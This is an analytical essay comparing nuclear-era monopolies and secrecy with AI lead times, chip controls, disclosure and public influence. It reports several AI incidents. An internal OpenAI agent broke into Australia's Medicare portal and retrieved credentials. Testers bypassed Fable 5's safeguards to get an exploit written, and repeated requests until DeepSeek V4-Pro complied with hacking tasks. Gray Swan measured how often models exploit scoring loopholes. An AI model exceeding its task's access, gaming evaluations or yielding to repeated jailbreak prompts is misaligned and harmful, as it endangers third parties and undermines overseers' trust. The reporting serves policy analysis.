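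David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls the gain slight but possibly important strategically, which seems right. The Korean War began only ten months after the first Soviet test, so with another year or two of monopoly, the United States would still have been the only nuclear power when the war started.

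### Why control of the material did not last

By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord explains that this could not work for long because there is too much low-grade ore in the world for anyone to control it all.

Espionage made the ore monopoly less useful even before the monopoly failed. The Soviet Union's poor ore was adequate for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen plutonium design therefore let Soviet scientists take the route that suited their ore. K and M are not independent in the formula, because a rival who knows a better method can need less material or use worse material.

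Better technology later lowered the barrier again. Wartime engineers in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on using centrifuges to separate uranium. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and they were about 50 times more efficient than other methods.

Countries could then steal or buy centrifuge designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco in the early 1970s. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment programme. His network of middlemen and workshops later supplied designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and also sold Libya drawings for a bomb. The network collapsed after inspectors found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya in 2003.

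Among Khan's customers, Libya had the money, the drawings and many of the parts but never got an enrichment plant working, while Iran succeeded after the early failures that Carrigan describes. A country that buys a design avoids much of the research, but it still has to make thousands of delicate machines run together for years.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. He was wrong partly because fissile material is hard to make, but that can't be the whole reason, because Japan and Germany could have made it decades ago. Many capable countries relied on American protection instead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most states not to build the bomb and subjected their civilian plants to inspection, and those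 that tried anyway risked sanctions or attack. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Much of the reason so few states have the bomb is therefore that capable countries put off building it, in most cases indefinitely. Attributing the small number entirely to the difficulty of making fissile material would lead us to expect too much from a similar barrier in AI.

### Measuring the lag in AI

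For AI, the best-measured lag is between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. This lag is roughly how long a developer and its customers have a capability to themselves before anyone with enough chips can run it without supervision. It also roughly indicates the gap between the United States and China, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

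In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lag the best closed models by four months. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. It treated the closed model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples.

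That is a generous standard. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag rises to six months. Noisier scores also make the lag look shorter under the generous standard, because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better.

The estimated length of a lead depends heavily on the date it is counted from, as one of Epoch's own examples shows. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That beat OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and had come out more than eight months earlier, in August 2025. It did not beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and had come out five months earlier, in November. Epoch counts from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, when the frontier moved past K2.6's score, which gives a lag of five months. A government asking how soon others will have what GPT-5 could do would count from GPT-5's release and get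 a lag of more than eight months.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Applying that factor to Epoch's estimate would give a gap of nearly eight months. But private tests may overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly.

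The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but only on hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. One of these networks takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

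GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On the simulated attacks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of seven months. AISI has less confidence in the longer figure because it is based on fewer tests, and the simulated networks have no defenders. But I would not dismiss the seven-month figure, because a long attack is closer to what a government would worry about.

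Other results suggest that the gap on hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test on 41 vulnerabilities from Chrome's software, in which Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but couldn't manage the hardest stages of an attack. Only the Epoch figure measures the gap in months, and it covers a single skill.

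The four-month AI lag and the four-year American nuclear monopoly measure different things, so they don't show that AI spreads twelve times as fast. The Soviet test ended a monopoly on a fixed capability, whereas the AI lag is the distance to a frontier that keeps moving. A rival four months behind will reach today's frontier in four months, but the leader will have moved on by then. It would be fairer to compare how long a rival takes to match one dangerous capability. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models should reach that level between August and November 2026, though AISI says its results don't predict whether they will.

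### Copying, imitating and giving away

An AI rival has three quick ways to close the gap. It can steal the leader's weights, train its own model on the leading model's answers (distillation), or wait for somebody to release an equivalent model.

Stealing the weights is the fastest way to catch up. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen ideas will matter less for AI if progress comes mainly from using more compute, and that a spy can't easily pass on a researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing. Both points concern learning to build a model, which a thief who has the weights can skip. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be stealing a finished bomb that the thief could then copy for almost nothing. But the thief would still be poorly prepared to build the next model, and so would fall behind again as the leading models improved.

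Distillation is slower and less complete. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. This would make sense if the American models refuse most dangerous requests, since a student model cannot learn much from refusals. Safeguards would then protect the lead as well as the public, and the lag would be longest for the skills that developers try hardest to withhold.

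Open release is the only one of the three that needs no wrongdoing or effort by the rival. The developer cannot take the weights back and, as AISI points out, can no longer monitor or ban users. Training a model to refuse doesn't help much. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times until it complied.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A closed model can be withdrawn, and the American government tried to withdraw one in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

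On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to either model without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

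The US government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Amazon researchers had raised the alarm after finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

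This was a dispute about lead time. If rivals already had the capability, withholding Fable 5 gained the United States nothing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying that they did, but its claim is specific enough for others to test. In their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, also had the capability, and whether the department had tested them by the same standard (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

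The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. A letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 after almost three weeks. During that time Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

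It is uncertain whether the government can do this again. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. For years the department had told companies that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

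The episode shows that a government can shut off a closed model within hours, which it could never do with an open-weight one. The order was supposed to stop foreign intelligence services from using the model, but it also stopped American hospitals and programmers. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so the lead in possessing the technology survived, but hardly anyone benefited from it during those weeks.

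### Chips as the physical barrier

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles fissile material. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and they are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and the Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines. These restrictions lengthen M for China by limiting the chips it can buy and making it harder to produce its own.

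American policy has since become less strict. On December 8, 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. A licence doesn't guarantee a sale, because the Chinese government has been pressing Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But these controls are a less dependable barrier than a shortage of ore, because the US government can relax them for a share of the revenue.

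Smuggling also weakens the controls. On the day of Trump's announcement, the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. A leading training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands, so this network alone could not have supplied a frontier developer, though it could have supplied a company that wanted to run a stolen or downloaded model. Prosecutors only know about the smugglers they catch, so the total number of smuggled chips could be larger.

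The history of uranium suggests another weakness, that a rival may find a method that needs less of the scarce input. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to its 150.0. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and if Moonshot learned from other companies' models, K2.5 also benefited from the compute used to train them. Even so, a shortage of chips did not keep K2.5 far behind, because knowledge made up for material, as it had with the plutonium design.

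### What a copy still needs

A stolen bomb design still needs fissile material, which each bomb uses up, while stolen model weights need only chips, which the thief can reuse for other tasks or other stolen models. Chips are also far more plentiful than weapons-grade uranium and are found in ordinary commercial data centres. Klyman and Piliero's scepticism about the comparison holds up well on this point.

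Defenders of chip controls reply that running a model at scale, and training its successor, still takes many scarce chips. By AISI's figures, one long simulated attack cost about $46 in computing at advertised prices with GLM-5.2, and just over a dollar with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost around $46,000, which a criminal gang could afford, let alone a state, so chip controls won't stop attacks on that scale. A billion attempts, or an equivalent amount of research, would cost $46 billion, and at that scale the shortage of chips is a real limit.

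The length of a lead depends on what the leader is worried about. If the worry is a single attack, the lead ends when the weights leak or an open-weight model catches up, which on current evidence takes months. If the worry is a rival putting millions of copies of a model to work across its economy and laboratories, the lead lasts until the rival has enough chips to do so. Nobody has measured how long that would take as well as Epoch and AISI have measured the lag between models.

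## Finding out how much of the development is hidden

Epoch and AISI estimated the AI lag from released models, so the real length of a lead also depends on what developers hide.

A developer can hide that a project exists, how the technology works, what it can do, and what has gone wrong. A government can't ask for limits on a project it has never heard of. If it knows about the project but not the methods, it can still negotiate, though it can't copy the work. If it doesn't know what the technology can do, it has to guess how urgent an agreement is. And if it doesn't hear about accidents, it will underestimate a danger that may threaten both sides.

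### The physicists who would not keep quiet

Scientists tried to keep nuclear research secret before any government did. Ord describes how Szilárd thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea to himself because of its possible military uses. When news of fission came out in January 1939, he expected Fermi and Joliot-Curie to have the same idea and wanted to ask them not to publish. A bad cold delayed him, and after he recovered he had to keep pressing Fermi to stay quiet.

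Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, in *Nature* on March 18 and April 22, 1939. The April article showed that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. On April 29 the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions. The same day, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office began immediately afterward.

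Ord thinks nobody could have contained the news after the French articles. Withholding those articles may not have gained much time, because several physicists had already seen the possibility for themselves. Szilárd needed all of them to cooperate but could not make them.

Leo Szilard had more success keeping a measurement secret. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish a result showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and would suit a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, and the German programme turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this hurt the programme, since some German scientists knew that purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive. Still, the two cases suggest that a measurement is more worth keeping secret than an idea. Many physicists could think of a chain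 reaction once they knew about fission, but finding the right figure for graphite took a careful experiment.

### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, which the historian of science Shapin (2021) reviews in *Loose Talk*, is the fullest history of American nuclear secrecy. When the army took over the bomb project in 1942, it vetted staff, censored their communications and put up fences. It also relied on compartmentalisation, telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. Wellerstein guesses that before Hiroshima perhaps 1 percent of the employees knew they were working on an atomic weapon. With a peak workforce of 125,000, that would be about 1,250 people.

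Compartmentalisation hindered the science. Oppenheimer, who led the research, told Groves that he could not make progress unless scientists could talk freely across specialisms. He got his way, and the heads of the research divisions at Los Alamos met regularly to share their problems.

The army also hid the money. The project spent about $1.8 billion in its last three years, according to Ord, yet Groves counted only seven members of Congress who officially knew about the bomb. The secrecy was partly for fear of leaks and partly because elected politicians might decide the bomb was a waste of money and stop paying for it. President Roosevelt did not even tell his vice-president, Harry Truman, who learned of the bomb only when he became president in April 1945.

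Three months later, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a terrible new weapon. Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because his spies had already told him. Secrecy had hidden the project more effectively from the American public, whose taxes paid for it, than from the Soviet Union.

A halt in publication can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

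### What the government released in 1945, and what it locked up in 1946

Hiroshima showed what the bomb could do and revealed what Shapin calls the biggest secret, that such a weapon could be built at all. The Smyth Report, released days later, partly explained how. It covered the project's organisation, the basic techniques for making fissile material, the physics of chain reactions and a few facts about how the weapon was put together. It had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Even physicists who had worked on the bomb learned from it what their colleagues in other specialisms had been doing.

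Officials defended publishing the report by saying that everything in it was already common knowledge among specialists, would soon come out anyway, or was not essential to a country building a bomb. The report also helped maintain secrecy, because it marked the limit of what scientists could safely discuss.

Congress then wrote a much broader limit into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissile material and using it for power. Anyone who passed on such data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced life imprisonment or death. The data was secret from its creation, no matter who produced it or where, so people later called it "born secret". In principle, this included a new idea about bombs from a physicist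 who had never worked for the government.

The rule put the Atomic Energy Commission, which managed the secrets, in an awkward position. Academic physicists with no link to the project began publishing articles with titles like "How to Make an Atom Bomb", using only public sources. Censoring an article confirmed that it contained real secrets, and approving one seemed to confirm that its contents were right, so the commission's standard answer became "no comment".

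Governments hid nuclear accidents too. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led states to adopt a convention on early notification, which requires members to promptly tell affected countries about a nuclear accident whose fallout may cross borders.

### How AI research became less open

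Modern AI began far more openly. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it for its GPT series.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model's weights, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger and larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full one in November. But it explained from the start how it had built the model, and the GPT-3 paper of 2020 still gave the new model's size and the mix of its training data.

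The GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave neither. OpenAI also withheld the hardware, the amount of compute and the training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because withholding the details would serve both. In October 2023, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported a complaint from Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani that companies were becoming less transparent.

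Bommasani and his colleagues built the index to measure the problem. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition, which scores 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information about their flagship models. Of these items, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and whether the company reports security incidents. The team asked companies to submit reports, and compiled the information itself for six that had not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

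The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Seven prominent companies (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 36. Companies were most secretive about training data, compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. OpenAI and Google scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and design.

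The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, led with the drop but rightly advised care in reading it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the new edition changed the items and made several stricter. It also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half the fall.

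Some of the remaining decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent.

Another weakness of the index for arms control is that it counts all items equally. A company can raise its score as much by publishing its water use as by publishing its compute, but a rival government cares far more about compute. IBM's score of 95 would also do little to reassure that government, since IBM does not build the most capable models.

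The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the research company SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released since 2021 by nine large Chinese developers. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch day. These counts give minor models as much weight as flagships, but SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier model that covered hacking, biological risks and loss of control, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do.

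Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, however, so outsiders can run the tests themselves, as AISI did with GLM-5.2. Leading Chinese companies often leave the testing to others, whereas the leading American companies mostly publish test results without releasing the model.

### Models that only the developer uses

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI model in its own work before or without public release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, write that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate their research, with little outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal models can be set up differently from public ones and have privileged access to the company's systems. Customers and journalists never see internal models, so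 they can't find faults in them as they can in released ones. Most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model.

A little algebra shows how this affects lead time. Let *g* be the gap in months between the leader's release of a capability and the follower's. Let *L* and *F* be how long the leader and the follower each use such a model privately before releasing it. Then

real gap = *g* + *L* − *F*

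Suppose the public gap is four months, the leader waits three months before release and the follower waits one. The real gap is then six months. If both wait equally long, the public gap equals the real one. These waiting times are invented, because outsiders rarely know the true ones.

Outsiders learn some things from the figures companies choose to publish, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose an internal model's capabilities, what the company uses it for, its safeguards, and who is responsible for it. Some of this could go into public documents, and the rest into the private periodic reports that regulators expect under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) and the European Union's code of practice.

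A private report informs the government that receives it but doesn't reassure a rival government, which can't read it and may well wonder what it contains.

### When Australia found out

Sometimes outsiders hear about an internal model only because it has done something wrong. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental, meant only for internal use, and lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that medical records were involved.

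Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs who knew what and when from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on September 19.

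In total, 92 days passed between the break-in and the news reaching the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell the Australians. The message then took nine days to travel through the government. A duty to report promptly would have shortened the 29 days, and an agreed contact point might have shortened the nine, but neither would help with an incident the developer has not noticed.

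Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying OpenAI had since learned to give notice even with partial information.

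His original reason has some merit, since a hasty warning can be wrong, but the extra weeks did not produce a reliable account. The September 10 email said the company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). The later statement, according to IT-Online, listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Australia is an American ally, and an adversary would have less reason to expect such an email and more reason to suspect that somebody had sent the agent on purpose. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

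### Why governments and companies keep secrets

The bomb was kept secret mainly for state security, although officials also withheld information from Congress to protect their budget. In AI, the main cause of secrecy is commercial rivalry, because a company that explains how it trained a model saves its competitors the cost of finding out.

Lawsuits are probably another reason for secrecy, at least about training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and other companies can see that publishing a detailed list of their sources might expose them to similar claims.

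Security is becoming a bigger reason for keeping AI development secret. Companies guard their model weights against theft, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department treated Anthropic's models as controlled technology. But the United States has no counterpart to Restricted Data for AI, so a researcher who independently finds a better way to train models can normally publish it.

How secrecy might end depends on its cause. President Truman's government could release the Smyth Report because it owned the secrets. A government that wants openness from AI companies has to pass a law, bargain with them, or let their customers apply pressure. Customer pressure may already work to some extent, since the Transparency Index found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose much more than the rest.

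An AI company also has to reveal some things that a wartime army could hide. It needs investors and customers, so it can hardly conceal that it exists, and it has to advertise what its products can do.

### Is AI still more open than nuclear technology was?

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe listed secrecy as a difference between nuclear technology and AI, describing AI as "more international, broadly held, and public". Much of that is still true, since anyone can download strong models and universities still publish. But at the leading American companies, the difference has largely disappeared for methods. The Smyth Report included more information about how to make plutonium than the GPT-4 report did about how to train GPT-4.

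The difference is clearest for what a finished model can do. Leading American developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators such as AISI also test some models, occasionally before release. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project could have done anything similar in 1944. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer or a foreign government can learn a lot from figures like these.

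System cards are weaker evidence than independent tests, because the developer chooses what to test and what to publish. Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that companies often leave out details that others would need to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't rule out that a model had seen the answers. Most public safety data still comes from the developers.

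Disclosure laws help most with internal models and incidents, where voluntary disclosure is weakest. But the laws are new, and several of the reports they require are private. Zaidi and Dafoe's distinction therefore still holds for released models, but only weakly for internal ones.

### What secrecy gains and costs

The best argument for secrecy is that it slows the spread of dangerous technology, as it may have done with graphite. But in AI, hiding the method seems to gain little time once a rival knows that something is possible. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and published much of its own method. DeepSeek might have taken longer if the AI field had been more secretive, or less time if OpenAI had explained everything, so it's unclear exactly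 how much time secrecy gained, though it was probably months.

Secrecy lets errors go unchecked. Bothe's mistake about graphite survived partly because the correct measurement was secret. That helped the Allies, but secrecy can also leave a developer or its whole industry relying on a mistake. If one AI company learns that a safeguard fails and says nothing, others may go on using it. Secrecy can also slow the people it is meant to protect. Shapin describes how political vetting and compartmentalisation hampered American weapons laboratories around 1950, when they needed as many talented scientists as they could get.

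Secrecy also leads rivals to assume the worst. After the war, people who wanted international control warned that American secrecy would set off an arms race, and Shapin thinks events proved them right. The race did follow, but Stalin wanted a bomb badly enough that openness alone might not have prevented it. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a government unable to see what a rival is building will plan for something close to the most dangerous possibility.

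These benefits and harms depend on which of the four things a developer hides. Keeping methods secret slows rivals most, while hiding accidents hardly slows them and deprives them of warnings they need. A developer can therefore guard its training methods and still report its failures. Some disclosures are risky, because the details of a break-in may help the next attacker, and news of a capability can spur rivals on, as Hiroshima did. That justifies holding back some details until the victim has fixed the weakness, but not hiding them from the victim.

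| What a developer can hide | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI in 2026 | How outsiders find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | The US hid it from the public and nearly all of Congress until August 1945 | Companies are public, but they can keep individual models private | Spies, leaks, sudden silence in the journals |
| How it works | The US published an outline in 1945, then made new data secret from its creation | Closed developers withhold most details; open-weight developers release the weights and some methods | Papers, staff who move, independent discovery |
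| What it can do | Hiroshima revealed it | System cards and outside tests cover many released models; outsiders know little about internal ones | Using or testing the model |
| What has gone wrong | The Soviet Union hid the 1957 explosion for 32 years; a 1986 convention now requires notice of accidents that may cross borders | Developers still decide much of what to report and when; new laws require some reports, often private | Victims who notice, developers who own up |

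## Judging how far the public takes part in the decision

Politicians, newspapers and pollsters discuss AI constantly, so "little public debate" is the wrong description if it means little talk. But people can discuss a technology a great deal without affecting whether or how it is built. Their influence matters more for arms control than how much they talk, because a government under no pressure may never negotiate, and one that signs a treaty needs enough support at home to ratify it and keep to it.

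The public's influence on a decision is hard to observe directly, but it usually leaves three signs: the debate takes place before the decision, the people debating have the relevant facts, and a body that answers to them, such as a legislature, can change the outcome. One sign without the others is weak evidence of influence. For example, a legislature with the power to refuse funding can't use it to stop a project it doesn't know about.

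### Three decisions about the bomb

The American public had no part in the decision to use the bomb in 1945, and the scientists had very little. Ord describes how President Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small committee of senior officials. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, then told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up another small group, the Interim Committee, to advise on the bomb. On June 1 the committee recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

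Some scientists objected to using the bomb without warning. In the Franck Report of June 11, a group in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The Interim Committee had its scientific panel look for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender, and the panel reluctantly concluded that there wasn't one. In July, Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had heard the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. According to Ord, the petition never reached Truman, and Groves later fired many of the signers.

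There was therefore an informed argument before the decision, but the decision-makers did not have to answer it. The public may have had an indirect effect through Congress. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Officials who expect to account for their spending have a reason to use what they bought, and Ord thinks this may have played some part.

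Britain's decision to build a bomb was even more private. Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers made it on January 8, 1947. Attlee left out two senior ministers who had objected to the cost, and he did not tell the full cabinet. Parliament learned of the decision 16 months later, when the defence minister mentioned atomic weapons in answer to a question. Parliament could have refused to fund the work, but by then it was well under way.

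The American decision on the hydrogen bomb was less secret. This weapon gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer unanimously advised against a crash programme to build it. The debate was supposed to stay secret, but a senator let it slip on television in November and the newspapers reported it. Truman approved the programme on January 31, 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes, and announced his decision the same day.

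By then the public knew roughly what was at stake, but not what the scientists had advised. Congress's atomic energy committee knew much more, and its chairman pressed hard for the bomb, so in this case an informed elected body made restraint less likely.

### When protest made a difference

The public had more influence over nuclear testing. On March 1, 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with three times the expected power, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. Fallout covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Over the next few years, scientists found that tests had left radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. Protest movements grew in several countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing from 1958 to 1961, and in August 1963 they signed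 a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

All three signs were present in the United States. Each series of nuclear tests required a new decision, so the public could debate it beforehand. Independent scientists could measure fallout without the government's permission, and families in St. Louis sent in their children's baby teeth for analysis. The Senate had to approve the treaty.

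Protest was only one cause of the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Each could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It still allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Protest helped get rid of most of the fallout but didn't slow the building of weapons.

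Supporters of the freeze movement of the 1980s wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in most of the states that put it on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983. But none of these votes bound President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze and won 49 of the 50 states in 1984. Historians still disagree about whether the movement helped bring about the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles, or whether Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in Moscow is enough to explain it.

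### Experts as a substitute for the public

Most people can't judge a bomb design or a training run, so experts may have to exert influence on their behalf. Maas thinks "epistemic communities" can set arms control in motion. These are organised networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what governments should do about it. They can work out a proposal before politicians want one, explain it to officials, and persuade their counterparts in a rival country. In November 1945, some of the scientists who had built the first bombs founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) extends the federation's work to AI.

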